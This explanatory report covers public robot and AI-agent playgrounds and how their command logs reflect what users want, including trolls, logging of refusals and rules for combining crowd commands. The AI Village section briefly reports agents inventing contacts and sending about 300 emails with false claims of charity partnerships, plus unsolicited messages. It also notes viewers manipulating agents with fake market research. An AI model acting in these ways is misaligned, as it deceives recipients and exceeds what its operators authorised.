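# Public robot and AI agent playgrounds: how to learn what people really want from open online testbeds

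## What a public playground is and what its log records

A public playground is an online testbed where the public can command a robot, a chatbot or a software agent and see the result. Researchers, companies and hobbyists have run such sites since the 1990s, partly to show people a machine and partly to record what they do with it. The log usually holds each command, when it was sent, an identifier for the user, what the system did next, and any rating the user gave. A command here means anything a user types or presses to make the system act, including a prompt to a chatbot.

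The web-controlled robot is the simplest kind of playground. On BluPe's *Run a policy*, a site live in 2026, a visitor types a task for real robot arms, picks an AI model to attempt it, and watches through live cameras for about five minutes. In a crowd-played game, many viewers of a live stream steer one character together. The best-known case is Twitch Plays Pokémon, which an anonymous developer started in February 2014 (*Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game*, 2018). Twitch Plays Robotics later used the same format for simulated robots. The builders of a chatbot that learns in public train it on what users say. Microsoft's Tay is the notorious example, and BlenderBot 3, which Meta put on a public web page in 2022, had more safeguards. In a voting arena such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor compares two systems' attempts at the same task and picks the better one. *RoboArena*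 (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) copied that design for robots, though it was not really public at first, because its first evaluators worked at seven universities.

### Why builders want commands from the public

Staff or paid annotators could write the commands instead, but people who write commands for a living write what the instructions suggest. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) gives an example. A dataset of more than 750,000 questions about images was motivated partly by the wish to help blind people, but its builders collected the questions from sighted crowdworkers, whom they told to "stump this smart robot". A later project, VizWiz, gathered questions from blind people about photographs they had taken themselves. Those questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, they almost always began with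 "what", and 21% of them required the system to read text. Existing models did badly on them. Some of that must be due to blurry photographs, but a contest to stump a robot would fail to reveal that blind people need labels read to them.

Robot datasets have the same weakness. ALFRED's annotators wrote instructions describing videos of a simulated robot pursuing only seven kinds of goals, such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere, so the instructions could hardly reveal any other kind of goal.

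Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) concluded in *BlenderBot 3* that builders should put their systems in front of the public. In their view, annotators' instructions largely determine what the data contain, whereas data from people who choose to use a system should better reflect what those people want. Some evidence supports this approach. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) built a fantasy role-playing game in which people talked with characters that learned. For conversations with real users, training on the players' dialogue was more efficient than training on crowdsourced data, and the dialogue was far cheaper to collect. However, this is a favourable case, because the players came to play and the system was built for play.

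Many people will probably also write a wider variety of tasks than one person writing the same number, even if nobody's commands are especially natural. In *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026), people wrote up to 50 test tasks each for a simulated robot that moves blocks. One person's tasks soon began to resemble each other, but when the researchers pooled ten tasks per person, variety kept rising with each contributor they added. They measured variety by how far apart the task descriptions lay in a language model's representation of meaning, so differences in phrasing probably account for part of the effect.

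Some builders open a playground out of curiosity. BluPe's operators say they put out a variety of objects "to see what people like to play with". That is a different question from what people would want a robot arm to do for them, and it will be tempting to answer both from the same log.

### The words, the outcome and the reason

A log does not separate the words of a command, the outcome the user wanted, and the user's reason for being there. From here on, "intent" means the outcome the user wanted, which the words may state only in part. The user might be there to meet a need, to play, or to test or attack the system.

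*Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* (Anetsberger and Bongard, 2016) describes the first Twitch Plays Robotics experiment, in which viewers typed commands to a robot. They issued "jump" 385 times in 22 days, more than any other command. After a command, viewers could reply "yes" or "no" to say whether the robot had obeyed.

One person tells the robot to jump because its foot is caught on the edge of a mat and she wants it on the other side. Stepping over would suit her just as well, but she says only "jump" and doesn't mention the mat. Another is testing whether the robot can leave the ground at all, so he learns something even if it stays put. A third is playing, and may enjoy seeing the robot topple onto its face more than a clean jump. The last wants to do harm. He hopes the robot will fall off its table, or he plans to reply "yes" after it lies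 still, so that it learns the wrong thing.

All of them leave the same four letters in the log, and their replies aren't a reliable way to tell them apart either. If the robot fails, the first two will probably answer "no". The attacker will answer "yes", and the person playing might too, because she enjoyed it.

This report uses three terms for users. A helper tries to give honest commands and feedback. A troll deliberately gives harmful, false or disruptive ones. A playful user wants to be amused or to see what the system does, without meaning to damage it. These are roles more than types of person, since someone who tests a robot honestly one minute may well be playing with it the next.

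Published figures for "trolls" are often based on a looser definition. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also counts "lazy trolls", people whose labels are careless or mistaken. The paper reports that crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages people wrote to BlenderBot 3 to be of poor quality, which includes messages that were off topic or made no sense. Only 42% of the poor messages, or about 13% of all messages, were rude or inappropriate, and some of those may have come from people who were joking.

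A feedback signal is a vote, rating, reply or correction that builders use to train or rank a system. Builders can misread it in the same ways as a command. Shani, Libov and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, Do You Want to Build a Snowman?*, sorted 1,692 playful requests to Amazon's voice assistant, meaning requests that the user did not intend literally. Explicit feedback, such as "You suck" and "I love you", was among the most common types. A builder who treated every such remark as a rating would be training the system on banter. A builder can also mistake a serious request for a joke, since someone who asks for adult diapers may be joking or placing a real order, and the wording doesn't show which.

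Playful commands express a real intent, so it would be wrong to discard them as noise. Someone who wants to see the robot topple wants a definite outcome, and a system that provides it has served her. People also get to know a machine by playing with it. *Interrogating AI* (2024), a study of playful use of ChatGPT, describes users who play to find the technology's limits and learn what it can do, as well as to have fun.

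They are nonetheless a poor guide to what a household would ask of a robot. De Vries and his co-authors sensibly predict that people will ask domestic robots to iron shirts, clean the floor, or find and pick up objects. A floor gets dirty again, so people repeat the request every week whether or not they find it interesting, while a playful command tends to lose its appeal once the user has seen the result. Visitors to a playground also have no laundry there, so they have no reason to make the dull requests.

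The little data available fits this. Play was so sparse in everyday Alexa traffic that labeling a plain random sample was impractical, so Shani and colleagues searched where they expected to find it. *All Work and No Play?* (Liao, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) studied a chatbot that answered questions about company matters for 377 new employees over six weeks, and 36% of its log was social conversation. The two studies count different things, and not all social talk is play, so the contrast is only suggestive. But if a third of the log is off-task when a company gives its staff a tool for one purpose, the share should be a good deal higher on a site presented as a playground.

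### How a log arises

A log counts commands, while the person reading it usually wants to know about people. A simple model connects the two. Ju and colleagues treat a chatbot's users as a mixture of groups, each with its own habits. If the model also allows for how much each group types, the share of a given command in the log is:

**share of the command = sum over groups of (v × n × p) ÷ sum over groups of (v × n)**

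Here *v* is the group's share of visitors and *n* is the number of commands its average member sends. *p* is the chance that each of those commands is the one in question, given the interface, the audience and what the system can do. The denominator is the average number of commands per visitor.

If 2% of visitors were trolls who sent 20 commands each, and the other 98% sent 2 each, trolls would supply an average of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 commands per visitor across all visitors, and everyone else would supply 0.98 × 2 = 1.96. The total would be 2.36, so trolls would account for 0.4 ÷ 2.36, or about 17%, of the commands in the log.

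The distortion can be much worse for a single command, because trolls may agree on what to type while other people ask for many different things. If half of the trolls' commands are one phrase, and that phrase makes up 1% of everyone else's commands, it will make up about 9% of the log, and trolls will have typed about 91% of those entries. A few coordinated users can therefore dominate a list of the most popular commands more easily than any other part of the log.

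These numbers are invented, but real participation can be lopsided too. In a later run of Twitch Plays Robotics, the median user gave 6 feedback signals, the mean was 38, and one person gave 3,963 (Matthews and Bongard, 2020, *Crowd grounding*). Nothing suggests that this person was a troll, but a devoted helper skews a log towards one person's taste just as a troll does. People who watch without typing have an *n* of zero, so their wishes don't count at all.

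A group's wishes depend on what is on the screen, but the *p* term is easier to overlook because people naturally think of those wishes as fixed. BluPe's page has shown "place green block on plate" already filled in as the task, so a run of green-block commands might reflect little more than a wish to press the button. The Twitch Plays Robotics interface in *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (2017) displayed the five commands that the robots obeyed best, which presumably encouraged viewers to type them again. Members of the public don't work from an annotator's instruction sheet, but they still see suggestions on the web page.

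An audience also affects what people ask for. BluPe warns visitors that everyone watching will see their name and task, so few people will type an embarrassing need, and joking becomes more rewarding.

The system's own behaviour also changes what people say to it. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports on chatbots that talked with people who had posted toxic comments online. Users showed hostility in 29% of conversations in the first wave of the study and 11% in the second, when the chatbots took a different approach. Because the comparison is between waves, the new approach may not explain all of the drop, but a drop that large is a reason not to treat the hostile share of a log as a fixed fact about the visitors.

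A system's abilities have a similar effect. Shani and colleagues point out that asking a voice assistant to order pizza was once a joke and later became an ordinary errand. Atreya and colleagues say one advantage of their arena is that evaluators can choose harder tasks as robot policies (the trained programs that turn camera images and a command into movements) improve. This is useful for ranking policies, but it makes it harder to learn what people want, because a rise in some request may mean only that the robot has become able to do it.

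All this makes it hard to infer from a log what visitors want. Suppose "jump" makes up 10% of the commands. Every visitor might type it one time in ten, or 90% of visitors might never type it. The second case could arise if one visitor in ten sends nine commands, a fifth of them "jump", while the rest send one command each. The busy visitors then supply half of the log, so "jump" still makes up 10% of it. An operator who records which user sent each command can tell the two cases apart by counting the users who typed "jump", but that count won't show whether they needed the robot to get over a mat.

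## Deciding who may give commands and what a command can do

An operator can count users only if the site gives each one some kind of identity, which is one of several choices to make before opening. Visitors may be anonymous or registered, and they may take turns or all command the machine at once. A turn may be free or require money, time or effort. Visitors may have a few buttons or a free-text box, and other people may or may not see what they type. Operators mostly make these choices to protect the machine or keep the site fun, but each choice also changes the log. In the model above, a registration form changes which groups turn up (*v*), a limit on turns changes how much each person sends (*n*), and the buttons and the audience change what people ask for (*p*).

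Most of the evidence here comes from four playgrounds, none of which was a controlled experiment. The operators told readers and reporters what happened and seldom kept counts, so their accounts are good evidence that something can happen but weak evidence of how often it does.

### Asking people to register

The Telegarden went online in June 1995. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist and artist, and his colleagues at the University of Southern California had mounted an industrial robot arm and a camera in a garden about six feet across. According to *The Tele-Garden* (Goldberg and Santarromana, 1995), anyone could look at the garden, but only people who let the other members see their email address could plant and water. The system logged what members did so they could follow each other's progress and offer advice.

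*The TeleGarden* (Goldberg, 1996) reported that by mid-April 1996, more than 100,000 different computers had accessed the home page and over 7,500 people had registered. The robot received about 5,000 movement requests a day, and a small group of loyal members came daily to talk in a "village square". According to *A Tele-Robotic Garden on the World Wide Web*, a post on the forum MetaFilter, members had to log in every week to keep their accounts and could not plant anything in their first week. The garden moved to a museum in Linz, Austria, in September 1996.

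The Telegarden seems to have been peaceful. Futility Closet's *The Telegarden* (2018) recounts that the organisers found "virtually no abusive language". Members asked each other to water their plants during holidays, and some chose planting spots to be near someone else.

Registration probably helped keep trolls out, since a vandal would have had to publish an email address and then wait a week. The commands also limited what a vandal could do after that. Users could only plant, water and look, so someone could perhaps overwater a neighbour's marigolds but couldn't dig them up. The people who used the web in 1995 were also an unusual group, and a garden attracts a different crowd from a gun. We can't tell from the Telegarden which of these things mattered most, and the remark about abusive language appeared in Futility Closet two decades later without a count of messages to support it.

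The loss of data is easier to see. If each visiting computer stood for one person, about 7.5% of visitors registered. This figure is rough, since some people use several computers and some computers have several users, but clearly most visitors never planted anything. Those who did were willing to show strangers their email address and come back every week. Researchers could learn a lot from their log about what keen members of an online garden want, but little about what the other 92% would have asked a robot arm to do.

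The rules also gave the most active members more say. Futility Closet reports that users could plant more seeds after every hundred hits. Under that rule, one person with 600 hits earns six chances to plant, while ten people with 60 hits each, the same total, earn none.

Still, an operator who wants to study users needs a way to link one person's commands. The operator can do this without asking for a name by storing a random code in the visitor's browser. This is enough to count how many people typed "jump", though a banned user can get a new code by clearing the browser's stored data. The operator can also let visitors give a command or two before they have to register, and keep a record of those commands. The operator can then compare those who registered with those who left, which was impossible for planting and watering at the Telegarden.

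### Taking turns or driving together

MSCHF, an art collective in Brooklyn, let the public drive an armed robot in an art gallery on 24 February 2021. The television station WHDH reported that MSCHF had bought a Spot, the four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, for $74,500 and fixed a paintball gun to its back. Government Technology's *Who can control this paintball gun-equipped robot dog?* describes the plan for the event, "Spot's Rampage", which was to run for a few hours. Anyone could join an online queue, and every two minutes the system would pick someone from it at random to drive the robot and fire the gun from a phone. Taking part was free, and Input reported that MSCHF would collect no data on the drivers.

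MSCHF wanted to draw attention to what robots like Spot could do for an army. Boston Dynamics condemned the event in advance and had suggested giving Spot an arm with a paintbrush instead, according to The Daily Dot. Perrotin, a gallery that shows MSCHF's work, says the drivers gradually destroyed the room and the robot.

Accounts differ on how it ended. The Conversation reported only that Spot stopped working properly. Perrotin says Boston Dynamics disabled it remotely through an undisclosed backdoor, but that is the artists' account. The coverage doesn't include a count of drivers, but at two minutes a turn, at most 90 people could have driven Spot, even if it ran for a full three hours.

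The artists gave the drivers a gun and an event with "rampage" in its name, and the drivers did what they had been invited to do, so it would be a mistake to call them trolls. The wreckage shows roughly what people do with a paintball gun when someone hands them one for two minutes, not that the public wants armed robots.

The design did sample visitors better than the Telegarden's, though. A random draw with turns of equal length prevents the lopsided participation seen in Twitch Plays Robotics, because a fanatic gets the same two minutes as a passer-by unless he wins the draw again. An anonymous record of what each driver did would have been about as evenly spread across people as a playground log can be, although it would have covered only people patient enough to queue. MSCHF kept no data on its drivers, which protected their privacy completely but left only impressions of what they did.

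The length of a turn also affects which tasks people try. Two minutes is enough time to shoot at a painting but not to tidy a room, so a log of two-minute turns will contain hardly any slow tasks, whether or not people want them. BluPe's limit of about five minutes must have some of the same effect.

Let's Robot, by contrast, let a whole audience drive at once. Jillian Ogle, a game designer in the San Francisco Bay Area, started it around 2014, when by her own account she knew nothing about robotics. Viewers of her stream on Twitch, a live video site, typed commands into the chat to move a robot or change its lights. In *Let's Robot*, an early forum post, she described building cardboard dungeons and going live once a week. When she spoke to Vice around the 2016 US presidential election, she had eight to ten robots.

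Viewers used the robots to explore the dungeons, to push food into the mouth of an intern whose head stuck up through a table, and to punch balloons dressed as the presidential candidates. They also drove the robots around a shared office and annoyed the other start-ups. Ogle had put coloured lights on the robots for fun, and found that viewers spent hours using them to make faces in a mirror. She said she had underestimated how much viewers cared that the robot was cute.

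She controlled the crowd mainly by making each command small. "Forward" moved the robot only a few inches, so a long trip needed many people to keep typing. When the chat was busy, she could switch to a vote. The interview, which also promoted Intel's developer tools, doesn't mention bans, filters, an emergency stop or the number of users.

Limiting each command to a small movement is a sensible safeguard, but it inflates the number of movement commands in the log. If "forward" moves a robot 10 centimetres, viewers need 30 commands to cross a three-metre room to a mirror, and only one to turn the lights red when the robot gets there. "Forward" would be far ahead in a table of the most popular commands, although the viewers only wanted to reach the mirror. Counting trips would be better than counting commands. This is fairly easy when one person drives, because an analyst can infer the purpose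 of a run of commands from its end at the mirror. It is much harder with a crowd, because each viewer is partly reacting to what the others have just made the robot do.

Ogle built a robot that carried a phone around outdoors so that viewers could play Pokémon Go, a game that requires walking. A disabled man who couldn't easily go outside emailed to thank her, because he loved Pokémon and had never been able to play the game. She learned his reason for driving the robot only from that email, since his commands in the chat would have looked like everyone else's.

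Ogle also sold some actions, and mentioned an offer to let anyone who donated $10 slap the staff in the face with a robot. By September 2018, according to Robohub's *Jillian Ogle is the first ‘Roboticist in Residence’ at Co-Lab* (2018), people could put their own robots on the platform, and some charged viewers small sums for access. A price keeps out casual vandals and limits how often anyone can act. A paid command is also better evidence than a free one that the user wanted the result, since people are less likely to pay for something on a whim. But a log of paid commands gives extra weight to the wishes of people with money to spare. Requiring effort instead, as the Telegarden did with its hundred hits, gives extra weight to people with time. The same concern applies to RoboArena's evaluation credits and the points in Twitch Plays Robotics.

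The platform later became Remo.tv, where each robot's owner seems to have handled most of the moderation, though the evidence is thin. In Strange Parts' *Building a robot YOU can drive around MY shop Pt.6*, a workshop owner named Scotty gave one named viewer control of his Remo.tv robot. Later, while connecting the robot to Twitch, he wanted to check that whoever was driving had a Twitch account so that he could moderate them (*Connecting the chat controlled robot to Twitch Pt3*).

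### Letting people type anything

The AI Village received a request for help with a holiday, which no one could send to a robot that accepts only "forward" and "left". Sage, a non-profit, opened the site on 2 April 2025 through its AI Digest project. Four AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, worked together in a group chat for about two hours a day. Their first goal was to raise money for charity. Any viewer could write in the same chat, and the agents could act on what they read.

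Some viewers asked for things that had nothing to do with charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that viewers invited the agents to play the word game Wordle, asked for a four-day Warsaw itinerary, and prompted an attempt at a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for pornography. The agents were easy to distract. One made an arcade game, another watched cat videos, and a third gave maths lessons in Spanish. The agents still raised $1,984, but the operators introduced chat moderation earlier than planned.

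The operators saw all these requests as distractions, but the requests differ greatly in their value to someone studying what people want from an AI agent. The person who asked for an itinerary was probably going to Warsaw, and the one who asked for maths lessons may have needed them. Those two requests could be the most useful lines in the log, and an operator who deletes everything off-task would lose them along with the OnlyFans joke.

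For their next goal, the agents spent May and June trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes viewers who told the agents they had no budget, offered to make phone calls for them and coached them through CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Others encouraged them to look at cat pictures or spread a "Liberation protocol". A few suggestions were hard to classify, such as one viewer's proposal that the agents keep diaries, which might have improved their memory or wasted their time.

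Help from people didn't always work. One agent made up a list of 93 contacts, and the agents then treated it as lost and kept searching for it over four days while several people told them it had never existed. In the end, 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park.

The clearest trolling came with the third goal, which was for each agent to open a shop and make the most profit. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, viewers fed the agents fake market research claiming that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears by 35%, and goldfish had risen 9,872%. Gemini switched its designs to squirrels and then to bears. Claude 3.7 Sonnet designed a shirt for an "AI Village Squirrel Squad". In the same weeks, another viewer worked out that Claude Opus 4 had spent more than 75 minutes failing to open its shop because the shop's name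 was too long. An AI model wrote AI Digest's summary, which carries a warning that it may contain errors, so the details are less certain than the general pattern.

The recaps don't show how much of the chat was help and how much was trouble. Their writers were choosing good stories, and a viewer who quietly fixes a broken form makes a worse story than one who causes trouble. A researcher could find out by labeling a random sample of the human messages in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains about 123,000 chat messages from agents and humans.

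The operators then closed the chat. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, explains that the first agents needed hand-holding but later ones could manage alone, and that the team wanted to be confident that any strategy was the agents' own. Trolling was not the main reason they gave. Binksmith says that viewers could write from April to August 2025, whereas Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says that the chat closed partway through the shop contest, which ran from 26 June to 16 July. Both may be right, since the operators probably opened and closed the chat more than once before August. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) records that when the contest ended, the operators told the agents that the chat was open again for a short holiday and that they did not need to follow viewers' suggestions. Anyone who uses the log should split it at these dates, because the agents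 had different orders in July than in April.

In 2026 the operators repeated the charity goal with more capable agents and a closed chat, and the agents raised only $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a less excited human audience, which had supplied most of the donations the year before, and attributes that lack of excitement partly to the closed chat. AI agents were also less of a novelty by then, and the new ones aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from this comparison how much the viewers had helped.

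The agents still caused problems after the chat was closed. Later in 2025, without prompting from viewers, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing false claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up many of the addresses. In December, some people received unsolicited thank-you messages from the agents and regarded them as spam. Willison wrote about one sent to the programmer Rob Pike, who was unhappy to receive it. The operators now require agents to get the recipient and text approved before contacting anyone new.

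That rule limits what the machine does, whereas closing the chat limits what people can ask. Limiting the machine is usually better for an operator who wants to learn from the public. A robot arm can sit in a padded cage with a cap on its speed and force while visitors type whatever they like. The log then contains the full range of requests, even though the arm carries out only the safe ones. It will still underrepresent the wishes that the arm can't fulfil, because people who see nothing happen will stop asking, but it will include some of them.

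### Keeping a record of refused commands

An operator has to refuse some commands outright, and leaving them out of the log can badly distort the record of what visitors asked for. Suppose visitors type 1,000 commands, of which 100 ask the robot to hit something. A filter stops 90 of those, along with 18 harmless commands such as "hit the light switch". If the system stores only the commands it runs, the log will hold 892 entries, of which 10, or 1.1%, are requests to hit something. The true share was 10%, but an analyst could not tell from the log that the other 90 requests had been made.

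Statisticians call data like this truncated, meaning that some cases left no record. If the operator records that a command arrived and that the filter stopped it as violent, but doesn't keep the words, the data are only censored, meaning that the analyst knows the case exists and part of what it contained. That is enough to get the total right, but someone has to read the words to discover that 18 of the 108 refusals, or one in six, were mistakes.

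Refusals also change what people type next. When the filter blocks a command, the user will often try something milder. If the log keeps only the second command, it looks like the user's first choice. Other people who see the refusal may not bother to try. Logging can't recover commands that nobody typed, but an analyst can look separately at each new visitor's first command, which they typed before any of their own commands had been refused.

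The system should store each command before applying any rules to it, then record whether it ran, changed or refused the command, which rule it applied, and what the user saw. It should also record when each rule took effect. If hostile commands halve in the week a new filter starts, the drop may be due to the filter rather than a change in the visitors. The AI Village dataset comes with a dated list of changes to the agents' instructions and tools, and its makers ask researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time. It's unclear from the dataset's description whether the data include messages that moderators removed, so anyone calculating the share of hostile messages should ask about that first.

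The strongest argument against keeping refused commands is privacy. They are more likely than other commands to contain abuse, threats or somebody's home address, and an operator may have good reason, or a legal duty, to delete them. The operator can delete the words and still keep a record that a command was refused. When a screenshot in the AI Village data contained personal information, the operators replaced it with a placeholder and marked the entry as redacted, so researchers can count the missing screenshots. An operator can do the same with text by having someone label the refused command, deleting the words after a fixed period, and keeping the label, the time and the user's code.

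Buttons are a harder case because users can't enter a command that has no button. A Telegarden member who wanted to pick a flower had no way to ask, so even a perfect log would not have recorded the wish. A text box labeled "What else would you like it to do?" would be an easy way to catch some of these wishes. The answers deserve less weight than real commands, since people give up nothing by asking for something that will never happen.

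### Consent and the audience

Visitors need to know who will see their commands, how long the operator will keep them, and whether researchers or a company training an AI system will get them. Visitors who agree to one of these haven't agreed to the others, and someone who is happy to command a robot in front of 50 strangers may not want a university to hold the transcript ten years later. The Telegarden at least had a clear rule that members had to let other members see an email address before they could plant. The AI Village dataset includes the chat but leaves out viewers' accounts, and researchers who want it must promise not to identify anyone and not to train AI systems on it without written permission. These precautions come close to what an operator should do when releasing a log, although people can still reveal who they are in what they write.

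People who never visit the site may need a warning too. The other start-ups in Ogle's building had strangers driving a camera around their office. Emails from AI Village agents carry a notice, quoted by a recipient in *Tagged for OEG Connect*, that the conversation is public by default, but someone who gets an unsolicited email sees it only after the exchange has begun.

People give different commands when others can see them, and an honest warning that commands are public probably strengthens the effect. Ogle's viewers wanted to "drive around and show people our face", which only makes sense with an audience. The fake market research in the AI Village also looks like a performance. The claims grew more absurd as viewers added to them, and eventually included a claim that the European Union had banned squirrel merchandise over an eavesdropping scandal. The first of ten such messages might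 be one person's idea and the other nine attempts to top it, so they aren't ten separate signs of what people want. Viewers probably wouldn't have sent most of them in private, with no one to amuse.

These are anecdotes, however, and none of the four operators ran the same system with and without an audience. That comparison would be easy where visitors take turns. The operator could decide at random whether each visitor's commands appear on the public stream, tell the visitor before the turn starts, and then have someone who doesn't know which commands were public label them as playful or serious. If 30% of visitors joked in public and 20% in private, about 300 visitors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. BluPe's format would suit this test well. On a crowd-driven robot, the operator would have to randomise whole sessions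 instead, because viewers who share a chat influence each other, and the test would need far more people.

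## Turning many people's commands into one action

When viewers share control of a robot, some will sometimes tell it to turn left while others tell it to turn right. The operator therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's commands into one action. The rule determines how much damage a few trolls can do and whether a sincere minority has any effect on the robot.

The simplest rule is to carry out every command in the order it arrives. If commands arrive faster than the machine can act, it has to skip most of them, and the rule becomes a random draw in which each command's chance of being carried out equals its share of the inputs. The system can instead collect votes for a few seconds, then carry out the command with the most votes (plurality rule) or require a command to get more than half (majority rule). The operator can also put one person in charge for a while, chosen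 either at random or for having tended to agree with the crowd. Another option is to let everyone vote but give more weight to people who have agreed with the crowd in the past.

### A path of ten steps

Suppose a robot must take ten correct steps in a row, and 15% of the inputs are disruptive. If it draws an input at random for each step, it succeeds with probability 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%, so the crowd needs about five attempts on average.

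If the crowd votes on each step, trolls who cast 15% of the votes will always lose, as long as the sincere voters agree. A small crowd is less safe because trolls are more likely to outnumber sincere voters by chance. If each voter has a 15% chance of being a troll, and the trolls all choose the same wrong command, 11 voters will complete the path about 97% of the time, but three voters will complete it only about 53% of the time.

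A random draw works much better if the operator draws one person to take all ten steps. If 15% of people are trolls, the robot gets through 85% of the time, because the operator has to avoid drawing a troll only once. MSCHF's queue for its armed robot used essentially this rule.

The last column of the table covers the case where there are no trolls but 30% of users sincerely want to go somewhere else, also ten steps away.

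| Rule | 15% trolls | 30% sincere minority |
|---|---|---|
| Every input in order, or a random draw at each step | Spoil about 80% of attempts | Get 30% of the steps but almost never arrive |
| Vote at each step | Almost never win if the others agree | Never arrive |
| Random person takes all ten steps | Spoil 15% of trips | Arrive on 30% of trips |
| Leader chosen for agreeing with the crowd | Rarely lead, unless they behave well first | Rarely lead |
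| Votes weighted by past agreement | Lose influence over time | Lose influence in the same way |

If the system draws a new command at random for each step, a minority that sends 30% of the commands controls about 30% of the movements but almost never gets a result that takes ten of its commands in a row. The chance of that is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. An operator who wants minorities to get some of what they ask for should give people whole turns.

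Voting also protects the machine less when sincere users disagree. If the sincere 85% split evenly among six reasonable commands, each command gets about 14%, and the trolls win with 15%. Split votes are more likely with a free-text box, where a simple count treats "go to the door" and "head for the door" as different commands.

The disruptive 15% of inputs may also come from very few people. In the earlier example, 2% of visitors typed fast enough to supply 17% of the commands. Counting one vote per person in each round would cut their share to about 2%, unless they opened extra accounts.

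### Twitch Plays Pokémon

The largest trial of these rules happened by accident, after the anonymous developer began streaming Pokémon Red on 12 February 2014. In this role-playing game, the player walks around a map, catches creatures and uses them in battles. A program read the chat and passed button names such as "up", "a" and "start" to the game. Twitch (2014) counted 1,165,140 people who entered commands and a peak of 121,000 viewers. The players finished the game in 16 days and almost 8 hours, about 15 times as long as the average of about 26 hours for one person.

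The number of commands is less certain. Twitch counted more than 122 million, but the researcher Alex Leavitt counted just over 50 million chat messages (Game Informer, 2014). The two totals are hard to reconcile because players sent their commands as chat messages. The average player sent about 105 commands by Twitch's count and at most about 43 by Leavitt's.

At first, Twitch Plays Pokemon used a mode that players later called "anarchy". The game ignored commands that arrived while the character was moving, and *Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch* (2019) explains that the program also skipped many waiting commands to shorten the queue. Each step was therefore close to a random draw from the viewers' commands. Viewers also saw the game 20 to 30 seconds late, so the character had already moved by the time they responded.

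In *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game*, Alberto Aleta and Yamir Moreno used the chat log to study the third day, when the character reached a path beside a ledge. One "down" at the wrong moment dropped it off the edge, and it had to walk back and start again. The best route takes less than two minutes, but the crowd needed over 15 hours.

The crowd's problems came from delay as well as trolls. Aleta and Moreno simulated a crowd whose members all sent the best command for the position on their screens, which was 25 seconds out of date. The character went round in a loop and never escaped. Adding people who pressed buttons at random broke the loop. Escape took almost 3,000 hours on average when they made up 1% of the crowd, and was fastest at about 40%. Trolls who only pressed "down" usually made things worse, but they could help a crowd that was otherwise too uniform.

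Aleta and Moreno conclude that players who deviated from the crowd made it possible to get past the ledge. This is true in their model, but its sincere players never learn to allow for the delay, whereas some real players surely did. The log recorded times only to the minute, so it can't show whether deviant commands got the character past the ledge in the real game. An operator with this problem should shorten the delay before trying to attract people who press buttons at random.

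The ledge also allowed a rough count of trolls, because "down" was rarely useful there. Among the most active 5% of players, who each sent more than 25 commands in this part of the game, 7% used "down" unusually often, and 1% used it for more than half of their commands. Some of them may have pressed it by mistake because of the delay. Still, anyone who watched the character fall repeatedly during the 15 hours the crowd was stuck would probably have guessed higher figures.

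Heavy users don't seem to have distorted this part of the log. Almost half of the players sent only one or two commands, and their mix of commands changed over time much as the most active players' did.

On the sixth day, after players had been stuck in a puzzle for almost 24 hours, the developer replaced anarchy with a vote. Every ten seconds, the game carried out the most popular command, which could now be a string of up to nine button presses. The developer soon cut the wait to five seconds, but many players hated the vote. They protested by sending "start9", which opened and closed the menu over and over. In three minutes, these messages rose from 4 a minute to more than 300. They stalled the game for over eight minutes, until the developer removed the vote.

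Many of the protesters were presumably sincere. They wanted to go back to a game that responded at once, even if it usually responded to someone else. A filter that deleted "start9" as trolling would have deleted one of the clearest preferences in the log. The protest also succeeded under a voting rule, which stops scattered trolls much better than it stops people who agree on what to type.

Two hours later, the developer let the players choose the rule by typing "democracy" or "anarchy". The game switched to voting when democracy's share passed 75% (later 80%) and returned to anarchy when it fell below 25% (later 50%). *Crowdsourcing Controller* (2022) notes that democracy made the character slower and more cautious but let players beat the hardest challenges.

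Of the nearly 400,000 people who voted, 54% voted only for democracy, 28% only for anarchy, and 18% for both. Yet the crowd played most of the game under anarchy. One reason is the high threshold for democracy, since the people who voted for it at least once add up to only 72%. Another is that when democracy won, its supporters stopped voting for it and started playing, so the anarchists soon took the game back. The Safari Zone, where the character could take a limited number of steps, was the only area where democracy's supporters learned to keep voting. An analyst who looked only at the time spent under each rule would wrongly conclude that the players preferred anarchy.

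### Comparing the rules on one task

Twitch Plays Pokémon can't show which rule works best, because the crowd used different rules in different parts of the game. Lasecki, Murray and colleagues (2011), in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces*, had already run a proper comparison of five rules using Legion, a system they built to let several paid online workers jointly operate a program on someone else's computer. The first rule gave one worker sole control, the second passed on every input, and the third had the workers vote once a second. The fourth gave a random worker control until that worker stopped responding. The fifth picked a new leader each second, choosing the worker with the best record of agreeing with the crowd.

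Legion updated each worker's record as follows:

**new weight = a × old weight + (1 − a) × agreement with the crowd**

Here *a* is a number below 1 that sets how slowly the past loses influence. In the voting version, a worker's agreement was the combined weight of everyone who chose the same command, divided by the number of voters. To choose leaders, Legion instead compared each worker's mix of commands with the whole crowd's.

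Suppose ten workers start with a weight of 1, eight keep pressing "up", two keep pressing "left", and *a* is 0.9. After one round of voting, each of the eight has a weight of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, and each of the two has 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. After ten rounds, or ten seconds, a vote from one of the two counts about half as much as a vote from one of the eight, whether the two are trolls or have seen a better route.

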